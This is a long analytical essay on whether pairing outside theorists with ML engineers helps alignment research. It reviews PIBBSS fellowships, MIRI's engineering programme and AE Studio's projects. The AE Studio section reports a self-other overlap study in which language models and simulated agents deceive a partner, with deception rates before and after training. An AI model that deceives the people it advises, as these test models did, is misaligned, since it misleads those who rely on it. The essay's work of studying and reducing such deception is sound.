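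The best-known tests on language models used simpler debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models argued about a story that the judge could not read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind study, covered a wider range of tasks with model judges. Debate again helped when the debaters could read something the judge could not. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Brown-Cohen co-authored both that study and the theorems. The advantage in both studies came mostly from access to a hidden text, whereas the theorems concern debaters who can out-calculate the judge. The experiments therefore provide little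 evidence yet about the case the theorists care about most.

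## Fellowships for researchers from other fields

Academics who receive the Alignment Project's grants stay at their universities, while a fellowship takes researchers out of their usual work for about three months and gives them a mentor who already works on alignment. Vaintrob's organisation, Principles of Intelligence, has run such a fellowship since 2022 for people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. The fellowship still has the organisation's former name, PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems.

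### From application to symposium

Most fellows have a doctorate or are working towards one, and they don't need a project when they apply. For the current Cape Town round, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words. Applicants then had interviews in which they discussed their interests, developed a proposal and found a mentor. By the time fellows arrive, someone in the field has usually agreed to supervise their research. Fellows in Cape Town get $3,000 a month, housing and meals at the office.

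In the 2023 round, for example, organisers Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić accepted 18 fellows and recruited 11 mentors. The fellows first joined reading groups on the risks of AI, then met at a retreat in June. They worked remotely for the first half of the programme and from a shared office in Prague for the second. Each fellow wrote reports at the start, middle and end on the project's goal, plan and progress, how the work might reduce risk, and how it might fail. In September the fellows presented their results at a public symposium with about 170 visitors.

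The reports were a response to the first round, in 2022, after which PIBBSS concluded that fellows had made decent progress but written too little of it down in a form that others could use. It suspected that academic habits were partly to blame, because fellows held back their results for a journal-style paper when a forum post would have brought criticism sooner. Ammann and Nešić think the reports increased both the amount and the quality of fellows' work in 2023.

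Fellows also learn which parts of their training are useful in alignment. A 2023 fellow wrote that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might not be useful in interpretability at all. It could take years to learn this in a university department where nobody works on language models.

### Mentors, research managers and engineers

Fellowship programmes tend to call all their help "research support", which can cover three different jobs. A mentor judges whether the question is worth asking and whether the results answer it. A research manager helps the fellow set goals, meet deadlines and get past obstacles. An engineer builds the experiment or fixes the one the fellow has built.

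Suppose a fellow from neuroscience wants to compare a language model's activations with brain recordings. The mentor might point out that a close match would not indicate whether the model is safe. The research manager might notice that the fellow has spent three weeks cleaning one dataset. The engineer might find that the code reads activations from the wrong layer, which the other two would probably miss.

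Several fellowship programmes now separate research supervision from management. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes this division in its job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. The manager meets 10 to 15 fellows every week and makes sure they have clear goals and timelines, while supervisors have the main responsibility for feedback on the fellows' work. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, gives each fellow a weekly meeting with an outside mentor and separate weekly support from a research manager. A fellow with both kinds of support can still be unable to get an experiment to run.

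PIBBSS developed its research management slowly. In 2023 its organisers, equivalent to one and a half full-time staff, met fellows occasionally and commented on drafts. It hired a dedicated programme director in 2024. In *Research Manager*, a job advertisement for Cape Town, Principles of Intelligence sought someone to keep about 24 fellows "unblocked" and maintain the standard of their research.

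### The rounds of 2022 to 2024

PIBBSS began in 2022 with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About 5 of the fellows came from philosophy, 4 from physics and complex systems, 4 from neuroscience and cognitive science, and the rest from biology, economics, chemistry and computational social science. PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of them made interesting progress on promising research, and that the fellowship significantly changed what 12 of them did. Of the 10 mentors who answered a survey, 8 said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

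The main technical weakness appeared in projects about present-day machine learning, such as one using evolutionary biology to think about how training shapes a model. PIBBSS concluded that these fellows needed to know more machine learning than it had managed to teach them. It planned to improve its teaching, give such projects more help, and prefer applicants who already had some machine-learning experience. This preference makes the fellowship partly a search for researchers skilled in both fields. PIBBSS also considered pairing fellows with junior AI researchers, but mainly to save mentors' time.

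In 2023 the typical fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022. Guillaume Corlouer's project from that round required little engineering. It compared the predictions of singular learning theory with simulations of ordinary training on models with only one or two weights. The results agreed with the theory when training moved from an ordinary region into a degenerate one. But training also seemed to get stuck in some degenerate regions, which the theory did not predict. Simulations this small need no special computing equipment, but they can't show whether large networks get stuck too.

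The 2024 round had 12 fellows, who spent the full three months at a shared office for AI safety researchers in London. According to PIBBSS, they were more senior than fellows in earlier rounds, and more of them worked with current machine-learning systems. Of the 8 mentors who rated their project's outcome, 6 gave it at least 7 out of 10, and 8 of 9 said they were likely to want to mentor again. These results are encouraging, but the mentors had helped to shape the projects they were rating, and nobody rated comparable work by people outside the programme.

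The improvements PIBBSS said were needed included a more cohesive group, more structured help after the fellowship and "additional technical support for experimental work". The need for technical support fits the change in the projects, because a fellow who studies the internals of a language model may well need an engineer, unlike a philosopher writing about agency.

### Matthew Clarke and features that occur together

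Clarke moved from biomedical research to interpretability in the 2024 round and studied the features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active. This is safest if features are active independently of one another, which researchers can check by counting.

For example, suppose feature A is active on 1% of tokens and feature B on 2%. If they are independent, both will be active on 0.02% of tokens, or about 200 in a million. The usual way to measure a departure from independence is the ratio

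P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B))

which is 1 for independent features. If A and B are active together on 5,000 tokens in a million, the ratio is 0.005/0.0002 = 25.

Clarke found that the features were not independent and that their co-occurrence was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few groups of features occur together far more often than a typical group does. A label for one feature may therefore leave out information that the whole group carries. The result is a little surprising because an autoencoder's training penalty favours giving a frequent combination its own feature, as in the diagonal example above. Clarke's result suggests that many combinations stay split across several features.

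The work needed code to run a model and an autoencoder over a lot of text and count how often features were active together. Even a modest dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs. PIBBSS credits Clarke with the discovery and praises his scientific rigour, but its retrospective does not record who wrote the code. Many biomedical researchers can program, so Clarke may have written it himself. Unless we know who wrote it, we can't count the project as a success for pairing.

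It is also unclear how much the biology mattered. Biologists often study co-occurrence, such as when they look for genes that are active together, but a statistician could have had the same idea. Clarke posted the work as *Compositionality and Ambiguity* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. One mentor described interpretability work from the 2024 round as "a 70th percentile paper", though PIBBSS does not name the project. That would be a good result for someone new to the field, but only modest support for the value of outside ideas.

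### Yevgeny Liokumovich and the terms Watanabe's formula leaves out

Liokumovich is an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto who specializes in geometric analysis. For his project, he derived smaller terms, both higher-order and constant, that Watanabe's free-energy formula, F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n, leaves out.

A model with one weight shows why a constant can matter. Take the loss L(w) = a·w², where a sets how steep the valley is, and suppose the learner's starting probabilities are flat with a density of 1. Then

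F = −log ∫ exp(−n·a·w²) dw = ½ log n + ½ log(a/π)

Making the valley 100 times steeper leaves λ at 1/2 but raises F by ½ log 100, or about 2.3. With 10,000 examples, adding 0.25 to λ would have the same effect, since 0.25 × log 10,000 is also about 2.3. Two solutions with the same loss and the same λ can therefore differ in probability. The steepness term matters less as n grows, because it stays constant while λ log n increases.

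Liokumovich also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice of starting probabilities that statisticians use to avoid favouring particular solutions. In simple cases like this one, the prior is proportional to the square root of the loss's curvature, so a steeper valley gets a higher starting probability. This subtracts ½ log a from F, which cancels the effect of the steepness.

The standard prior causes trouble when the bottom of the valley is completely flat. If L(w) = w⁴, the curvature at the best solution is zero, so the prior gives that solution a density of zero. Nearby, the density is proportional to |w|. The integral that determines F becomes

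∫ exp(−n·w⁴)·|w| dw = ½√(π/n)

up to a constant factor, so F grows as ½ log n. With flat starting probabilities it would grow as ¼ log n. A prior meant to be neutral has removed the advantage that singular learning theory gives to degenerate solutions, which is why the theory needs a different version of it.

PIBBSS describes this project as a set of derivations and mentions no experiments, so Liokumovich probably had little need for an engineer. He did need someone to direct him to a problem that suited his expertise, and PIBBSS says the move into alignment "may not have otherwise happened". An engineer would be useful at the next stage, to test whether the extra terms can be estimated in a real network. Researchers already struggle to estimate λ reliably in large networks.

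After the fellowship, Liokumovich planned to keep working with researchers who apply the theory to neural networks, and hoped to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Principles of Intelligence's *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* later advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. The topics included the geometric analysis of learning landscapes, which is close to his field, but the advertisement does not mention him.

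### Did PIBBSS supply the engineers?

In a fundraising appeal updated in January 2025, PIBBSS wrote that senior theorists often struggle to enter alignment because they have had little exposure to machine-learning engineering. It said it paired them with experienced research engineers and taught them to maintain code so that others could reproduce their results.

The appeal's only example is Adam Shai of Simplex. PIBBSS says it significantly improved the quality and throughput of his experimental work, and points to Lucas Teixeira, its research director and a former research engineer at the AI company Conjecture. Teixeira also co-authored Shai's 2024 fractal experiment.

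This is the best evidence that PIBBSS's engineering support helped anyone, but it is weak. It concerns one researcher, and it comes from an organisation that was asking for money and gave no figures. Shai also received this help as an affiliate. PIBBSS said when recruiting affiliates that they get a salary and tailored support for at least six months, so his case is little guide to what an engineer could do for a summer fellow.

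The fellowship had more money in 2025. According to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants for it totalling $1,686,290. The programme added a track on cooperation between AI systems, with places for up to six fellows. But the call for applicants offered mentors, retreats and talks without mentioning engineers, and the calls for the summer and winter 2026 rounds didn't mention them either.

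In early 2026 Principles of Intelligence advertised for research engineers to work in its own interpretability division, which was trying to finish papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. For the fellowship, it instead wanted a technical research manager who knew enough machine learning and mathematics to supervise fellows. The same person would also manage the Iliad Fellowship, another three-month programme in London. Such a manager could spot some technical mistakes but would have little time to build experiments.

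PIBBSS does not appear to have published a retrospective on its 2025 or summer 2026 round, so there is no public evidence that either round supplied fellows with research engineers, and no record of how many there were or what they achieved. Fellows may have had informal help from staff or from one another. In 2023, for instance, one fellow reported collaborating on engineering with two people they would not otherwise have worked with.

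Cost may be part of the explanation. PIBBSS estimated that an additional fellow cost about $30,000 for three months. An engineer at the bottom of Anthropic's salary range would cost about $79,000 for the same period, although a non-profit would probably pay less. In a 12-week programme, one engineer shared equally among 20 fellows would have three working days for each. Assigning the engineer to the few projects that depend on a difficult experiment would make more sense, since a project like Liokumovich's would barely use those three days.

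### Programmes that expect fellows to write the code

Anthropic's fellowship avoids the problem by asking applicants to know Python, the main programming language of machine learning. In its 2025 advertisement, Anthropic offered fellows mentorship from its researchers, funding for computing, and desks in Berkeley or London. Fellows would use external resources, such as open-source models, for an empirical project that fitted Anthropic's research priorities, and would aim to produce a public result such as a paper. The fellow is usually the engineer, and the mentor provides much of the direction.

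MATS also builds on its mentors' research. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS explains that it chooses scholars to fit the preferences of established mentors rather than for their original research ideas. The programme lasted 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and concentrated on scientific and engineering skills. MATS has research managers who help scholars plan and overcome obstacles, but the scholars generally run their own experiments. Kidd says most scholars are "Iterators", or fast experimenters.

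Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 because he thought it might develop more "Connectors", people who link theory to experiment. His support is more persuasive because he runs a programme that competes with PIBBSS for some funding. However, he says he doesn't really know how to evaluate this kind of speculative research. He also worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, and its engineering posts in 2026 suggest that its in-house research has moved that way. The fellowship remains broad, and its latest call invited ecologists, linguists and media scholars.

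Kidd thinks a programme for Connectors should ideally last 12 to 24 months. If he is right, three months is too short for most theorists to become good engineers, which is a reason to pair them with one. But a short programme leaves little time for two people to learn each other's vocabulary and agree on an experiment. An engineer would probably help most when the fellow arrives with a precise prediction, as Shai and his co-authors had with their fractal.

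### What happened to the fellows

PIBBSS says its fellowship has had more than 73 alumni, some of whom have gone on to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard. Others have done well without leaving their discipline. For example, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, wrote a paper on how liability law could reduce the risk of AI catastrophes. An engineer could not have contributed much to the paper, which attracted press coverage.

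Some results of the 2024 round did depend on experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes how Aron Vallinder and the mentor Edward Hughes studied whether language-model agents develop lasting norms of cooperation when they play economic games with one another. A conference on multi-agent systems accepted the work as an extended abstract. Agustín Martinez Suñé combined automated planning with language models to give measurable safety guarantees for AI agents, and the fellowship led directly to a postdoctoral offer.

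These outcomes can't show what engineering support adds, because PIBBSS has not published which fellows received any. Comparing years doesn't help much either. Between 2022 and 2024 PIBBSS recruited more experienced fellows, introduced the reports, hired a director and moved the programme into a shared office. Any of these changes could explain why the research improved. Experienced researchers who apply to an alignment fellowship are also more likely than their colleagues to enter the field without one.

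Outcome statistics from other programmes have similar problems. Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow* reports that 70% of the fellows in one round who applied for an extension received funding for it. The figure leaves out fellows who didn't apply, and winning an extension shows that a funder liked the project, not that the research succeeded.

PIBBSS could learn more with very little effort by recording who wrote the code for each project and how many days of engineering help the fellow received. A round has at most about two dozen fellows, so PIBBSS would need records from several rounds to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

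## Engineers hired or lent to carry out a theorist's ideas

In some projects, engineers join mainly to build what a theorist has decided to study. Between 2017 and 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, hired engineers to work on its theorists' ideas. AE Studio, a software consultancy, offers engineers to researchers who have an idea but can't easily test it.

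### From an idea to a test, and back

Suppose a biologist thinks that a neural network that often has to cope with damage will become modular, with separate parts doing separate jobs, and that modular networks are easier to make safe. Before an engineer can build this, someone has to specify what counts as damage, which number measures modularity and how big a change would matter. Some ideas never become that specific. Sutskever asked Aaronson every week for a mathematical definition of goodness, for instance, but this left Aaronson with nothing to hand to an engineer.

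Next, the engineer writes a prototype. The easiest way to damage a network is to switch off random neurons during training, a standard technique called dropout. But a network can keep working despite random losses by storing the same information in many places, which is nearly the opposite of modularity. The prototype could therefore run without errors and still test a different idea from the biologist's. One of them will probably notice the mismatch if they discuss the code, but they may both miss it if they only exchange a specification and a result.

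Suppose the measured modularity falls. The biologist could drop the idea, or reply that real injuries affect neighbouring cells and ask for a new prototype. That reply is reasonable the first time, but if the biologist has a similar one for every bad result, the engineer's work can never count against the idea.

A failed prototype is also weak evidence when nobody is sure that it tested the right thing. Say the idea has a 30% chance of being right and the prototype has an even chance of testing it properly. Assume that a proper test of a right idea always succeeds, and that everything else fails. After a failure, the chance that the idea is right is

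(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

If everyone had known that the prototype was faithful, the same failure would have ruled the idea out.

### MIRI hires engineers

Before 2017, MIRI mainly did mathematics, such as working out how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. That year, it said in a fundraising appeal that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers who could carry out experiments its researchers had in mind (MIRI, 2017). It expected such engineers to be easier to find than theorists able to work independently. The first recruits included Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years at Google and had a doctorate in mathematics.

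The new directions came from ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. Modern AI relies on gradient descent, which lowers a network's loss step by step. MIRI's theorists thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, so they wanted to find another general method of optimisation that people could understand from the start. In an update on the programme, MIRI (2018) said it was building software to test its researchers' intuitions. It wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

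The plan depended on MIRI's belief that it could now efficiently turn the work of excellent engineers into research progress, even if they had no background in machine learning and no research experience. Previously, MIRI said, it had known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician.

MIRI told applicants that they would get clear feedback, such as whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof. A type checker confirms that the parts of a program fit together, for example that a function meant for numbers never receives text. More elaborate types can guarantee that a function returns a sorted list, but a type checker cannot show whether sorting was relevant to the theorist's question. MIRI acknowledged that, for the moment, people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations to help them. It did not expect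 its new methods to perform tasks such as identifying pictures of cats any time soon.

Hiring went almost to plan. By December 2019, MIRI (2019) had eight more research staff and expected a ninth in February, bringing the team to 20. It spent around $6 million that year, compared with the $3.5 million it had forecast in 2017. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, had joined and was contributing ideas to the more engineering-oriented projects. His main aim was to make programming languages both fast and highly reliable, rather than simply to build what the theorists specified. He described looking for obstacles "in the surrounding research space" and removing them.

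The research went more slowly. Soares reported steady progress but said he had expected more exciting results by then. As an example of progress, he described realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He did not say what the engineers' code had contributed to such insights.

A year later, MIRI reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and scaled the work back. In MIRI's fuller account (2020), Soares said the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their implementation, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others looked for new directions.

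### Explaining MIRI's failure

The ideas may have been wrong. Soares still had some hope for the theory, but that is weak evidence that it was right. A theorist might keep believing in an idea because it was good and others had implemented it badly, but might also keep believing in a bad idea if no result could refute it.

MIRI's programme was probably harder to test because it was so far from deep learning. Timaeus could apply its measurements to existing networks and compare some of the results with known answers. MIRI's engineers had to build a new kind of system before anyone could observe how it behaved, and they couldn't borrow the standard models and tests of machine learning. This slowness mattered because MIRI believed that powerful AI might arrive before the work produced results. But avoiding gradient descent was the central idea, so MIRI couldn't have moved closer to deep learning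 without changing what it was testing.

Secrecy may also have contributed. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, because it feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. It could not tell in advance which insights would carry this risk. Interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for every number in a calculation, carries little because it makes a program more trustworthy but no faster. But probability theory turned out to be central to the development of machine learning. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

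MIRI expected this policy to make recruitment harder and to reduce feedback from visitors and outside researchers. The institute allowed exceptions. *What I'll Be Doing at MIRI*, for instance, describes an agreement with the institute that its author would keep working in public.

A later project shows how secrecy can interfere with a theorist's work with a team. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a small group that Soares mentored from September 2022. According to Kwa, Soares withheld most of his detailed models because they were too close to insights that could make AI more capable. The group talked with him for about four hours a day, one week in six. Kwa once asked which other research Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. Kwa worked on them intermittently for months before learning that Soares had never been very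 excited about either. Kwa also said that an outside researcher eventually pointed out enough problems that hearing them earlier would have been a reason to leave earlier.

Other members of the group were more positive. Jeremy Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more from the project than in any other period of his life, but he estimated that communication problems had roughly doubled the time the work took.

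These were junior researchers looking for problems to solve, not engineers with a specification, so their experience is only indirect evidence about 2017–2020. A second-hand report in the dialogue may be closer to the earlier programme: Kwa and an interviewer had both heard former MIRI employees complain about having to build a component without knowing what it was for. If this happened to the engineers hired after 2017, secrecy would have damaged the pairing directly, since an engineer who doesn't know a component's purpose can't notice that it tests the wrong thing.

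MIRI's claim that more engineers would speed up its research did not hold for this programme. MIRI hired nearly all the people it wanted and still made less progress than it expected. This is weak evidence against pairing in general, because the engineers seem to have had few results that could show a theorist was wrong. I expect the same problem to hamper any pair.

MIRI's account of 2020 fits this explanation. During the pandemic, some of its researchers lived and worked together in small groups outside the city. MIRI reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the questions that mattered most and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was giving up on the 2017 programme.

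MIRI did not publish the specifications, prototypes or results when it ended the work, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers built what the theorists asked for and found that it failed, or whether the theorists never managed to ask for anything definite. They also don't know how much time the engineers spent on the programme, or whether the engineers warned the theorists about problems. The budgets don't help, because they also cover mathematical research that MIRI continued to publish.

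When MIRI (2025) was raising money again, a reader asked for a list of its projects and their costs. An employee, giving a personal opinion, said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The dates suggest this may have been a different project. The employee also said MIRI's smaller, clearer projects had worked out more often than its larger or vaguer ones.

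### AE Studio's search for neglected ideas

Unlike MIRI, which hired engineers to work on ideas it already had, AE Studio started with engineers and looked for ideas. The consultancy had about 150 programmers, designers and machine-learning engineers when it announced its alignment plans. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on them. On its website, AE Studio says it gives researchers engineering teams, research management and computing power to help them quickly find out which ideas are real. The site lists collaborators from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Princeton and Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it is promotional material and omits what each of them received or contributed.

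The company argues that the field's money and talent are concentrated on a few approaches, and that trying many neglected ones makes it much more likely that someone will find one that works. If 100 ideas each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This helps only if the company can recognise the good idea. Suppose its tests pass 80% of good ideas but also 5% of bad ones. With one good idea and 99 bad ones, it should expect 0.8 good ideas and about five bad ones to pass, so only about one in seven of the ideas that pass would be good. Adding engineers would let the company test more ideas, but wouldn't improve that ratio unless they also made the tests better.

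### Networks that predict themselves

AE Studio's clearest case of working with an outside theorist is its work with Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist. Graziano studies the attention schema, a simplified model that the brain is thought to build of its own attention. People seem to use overlapping brain systems to model their own attention and other people's. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a neural network has to predict its own activations. They expected the network to become simpler, because a simple network is easier to predict.

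They gave each network this prediction as an extra task and trained it to minimise

L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)·Σᵢ(âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_c is the usual loss for classifying images or text, the aᵢ are n activations from a chosen layer, and the âᵢ are the network's predictions of them. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Training can shrink the last term by improving the predictions or by changing the activations. For example, if an activation is 2 and the network always predicts half the true value, the squared error is 1. Predicting three-quarters of the value would cut the error to 0.25, and so would reducing the activation to 1 while still predicting half of it.

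Premakumar and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, and trained each version ten times. They measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the last layer and by λ, the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, estimated using the same sampling method as Lau and colleagues. Both measures fell in all three tasks, except in the smallest digit networks, which failed to learn their main task when self-prediction counted for too much. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on film reviews.

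The estimates of λ have a weakness that also affects Timaeus's work. They depend on γ, the strength of the sampler's pull, which the researchers chose partly by judging the shape of the loss curves. For one weight with loss L = c·w², the estimate is

λ̂ = nβc / (2nβc + γ)

although the true λ is 1/2 for any positive c. The researchers set γ to 1,000 for the image networks. With the 60,000 training examples in the digit dataset and the usual β, this gives 0.46 when c is 1 but 0.26 when c is 0.1. Self-prediction might therefore have lowered the estimates by making the loss less steep, without making the networks simpler in the theory's sense. The film-review result is more convincing on this point. There γ was only 10, and with 25,000 examples the same change in steepness would lower the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.49.

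It is also unclear whether the effect was specific to self-prediction. The researchers compared their networks with ones that had no extra task, but a different extra task or an ordinary penalty on large weights might have had the same effect. In the digit network, the layer making the predictions received the activations it was supposed to predict, so it could in principle have copied them. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which discusses the same hypothesis, included a control for whether the benefits of an attention schema came just from added complexity. A similar control would have been useful in the self-prediction study.

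The paper suggests that an agent that models itself also becomes easier for others to predict, and therefore better at cooperating. The experiment didn't test this claim, which is the part most relevant to alignment. The specification covered much less than the idea, since the networks only classified images and text and never interacted with another agent. The researchers had a good reason to start with simple networks, because their complexity is easier to measure.

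Graziano is the paper's corresponding author, AE Studio funded the research, and at least three of the other six authors worked for the company. The paper doesn't record who proposed the experiment or wrote the code. Graziano and another colleague had already published work on artificial agents with an attention schema in 2021, so he didn't need AE Studio to test the theory on machines. The company's engineers may have made it practical to test more kinds of network and to estimate λ.

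### Training a model to treat others like itself

AE Studio's work on deception also started from neuroscience. Brain-imaging studies have found that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism respond to their own and other people's distress with unusually similar activity in a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an AI model might deceive others less if it represented them more as it represents itself. All five authors worked at AE Studio, so the company was applying an idea from published research itself rather than lending engineers to an outside theorist.

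They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether "you" or someone called Bob was planning to steal an object and needed a room recommendation. They then trained the model to minimise

D = (1/m)·Σᵢ(sᵢ − oᵢ)²

where the sᵢ are m activations from one layer for the prompt about the model itself, and the oᵢ are the matching activations for the prompt about Bob.

The main test uses a story in which the model and Bob, a burglar, both want to steal the same expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with a cheap object instead. The researchers trained each model five times and tested each resulting model on 250 versions of the story. They also tried two other stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which all three models had deceived Bob at least 98% of the time before training.

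| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The change carried over to new stories in the two larger models, but mostly not in the smallest. After training, when a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models still correctly identified where Bob would think it was 100% of the time, and the largest did so 95.2% of the time. On a general test of ability, Mistral's score barely changed, but Gemma's fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5. AE Studio is looking for methods that make models both safer and more capable, but this one slightly reduced the larger models'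 scores.

One critic pointed out that a language model would already name the valuable object's room when choosing for itself and the other room when advising Bob. Training that makes the two cases look alike may therefore just teach the model to give Bob the answer it would give itself. In this story that answer is honest because both want the same object. A better test would have Bob looking for a different object in a different room. An honest model would direct him there, while one that had learned to copy its own answer would send him to the wrong room.

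Vaiana replied to critics that the experiments compared trained models with untrained ones, and that the team had never claimed its method beat other interventions. He likened this to showing that a helicopter can fly without claiming that it is faster than a jet. This is a fair defence of the main result, but it leaves open whether the neuroscience mattered, because the only other method the paper tested was asking the model to be honest. Ordinary training on examples of honest answers might have worked as well.

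The starting rates also depend on the prompt's wording, since Mistral deceived Bob more often than chance only when the researchers told it to begin its answer with "I would". The size of the improvement differs between versions of the work. The abstract for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS conference site reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model.

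Gemma's deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the difference between its self and other activations did not change on the measure the team had used for the other two models. The team then measured the attention layers, a sensible choice because the training had acted on attention, and found that the difference there had fallen from 11 to 7.67. But the team chose this measure after the original one had shown no change, so it is weaker evidence that greater overlap caused the honesty.

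Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simulated agents to move towards a goal. One agent knew where the goal was, and another followed that agent. The researchers rewarded a deceptive version of the first agent for luring its follower to a false goal, then trained it further to increase self-other overlap. It then behaved much more like an honest agent, which they had never rewarded for deception. Average overlap over at least 500 episodes also distinguished the honest agent from the deceptive one perfectly. But they had trained only one agent of each kind, so this doesn't show that the measure would detect deception in other agents.

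The experiments didn't need much engineering capacity. All the training runs for the three language models took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the simulated agents ran on a laptop chip. One researcher skilled in both theory and machine-learning engineering could have done the work. AE Studio's staff may still have been the first to try the idea because the company pays people to look for neglected ideas.

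## Whether pairing settles the dispute, and what comparison would show it

One person with both skills could have run AE Studio's experiments on deception, and Simplex looks more like a team of such people than a set of pairs. So it is not obvious that the dispute over expertise ends once a theorist and an engineer share a project. The argument that it does runs like this:

1. A domain theorist and an ML engineer have complementary skills, so each makes the other's work more valuable.
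2. They can work together at a tolerable coordination cost.
3. What they produce is better than anything else the same money would buy.
4. The field therefore doesn't have to choose between outside ideas and machine-learning expertise.

There is decent evidence that the skills are complementary, and very little that a pair is the best use of the money.

### Complementary skills

Suppose a project succeeds only if its idea is right and its experiment tests the idea properly. In this invented example, the theorist's ideas are right 40% of the time, but the theorist's own experiments are sound only 30% of the time. For the engineer, the figures are 15% and 80%. If ideas and experiments succeed independently, each of them working alone succeeds on 12% of projects (0.4 × 0.3 and 0.15 × 0.8). A pair that combines the theorist's ideas with the engineer's experiments succeeds on

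0.4 × 0.8 = 32%

Two people working separately would expect 0.24 successes from two projects. The pair expects 0.32 from one, which is a third more.

The result depends on how good each person's ideas are. If the engineer's ideas were right 30% of the time, the two would do better working separately, with 0.36 expected successes. If the theorist's ideas were right only 15% of the time, the pair would do no better than the engineer alone and would take twice as many people. People who distrust theorists' ideas and people who distrust engineers' ideas will put different numbers into this calculation, so they'll disagree about pairing for the same reasons they disagreed before anyone proposed it.

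Engineers are indispensable to some projects. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the 2024 interviews by MATS Research, wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible without research engineers". But the theory behind that project came mostly from published papers, so the project is weaker evidence that the engineers needed a theorist working with them.

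One of the report's authors made a stronger claim for mixed teams, writing that five "Iterators", one "Amplifier" and one "Connector" would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. In the report, Iterators run experiments, Connectors link theory to experiment, and Amplifiers know enough of the research to be useful but are best at managing and communicating. The author gave no data for the comparison. The claim also isn't quite about domain theorists, because the report says that most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves.

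### Coordination costs

In the example, the pair loses its advantage if coordination problems cut its success rate from 32% to 24%. A pair that took twice as long over each project would do much worse than two people working apart. Jeremy Gillen estimated a delay of about that size in Nate Soares's group at MIRI, though secrecy probably caused much of it. Aaronson and Kirchner, by contrast, had a working watermark within months, on a problem that divided neatly into a proof and a program.

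The people with the most original ideas may also be the hardest to pair. Several interviewees at growing organisations told MATS Research that strong research vision seemed to go with less willingness to compromise. They had been trying to hire managers who also had vision, but decided to look mainly for collaborative skills. This is only an impression from people doing the hiring, but it led MATS to suggest that aspiring Connectors work on their willingness to compromise.

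A programme of pairs needs more management than a single pair, which needs little. The report's author estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. At that rate, the 40 people in 20 pairs would need four to eight managers, adding 10–20% to the salary bill if everyone earns the same.

### Learning the other half

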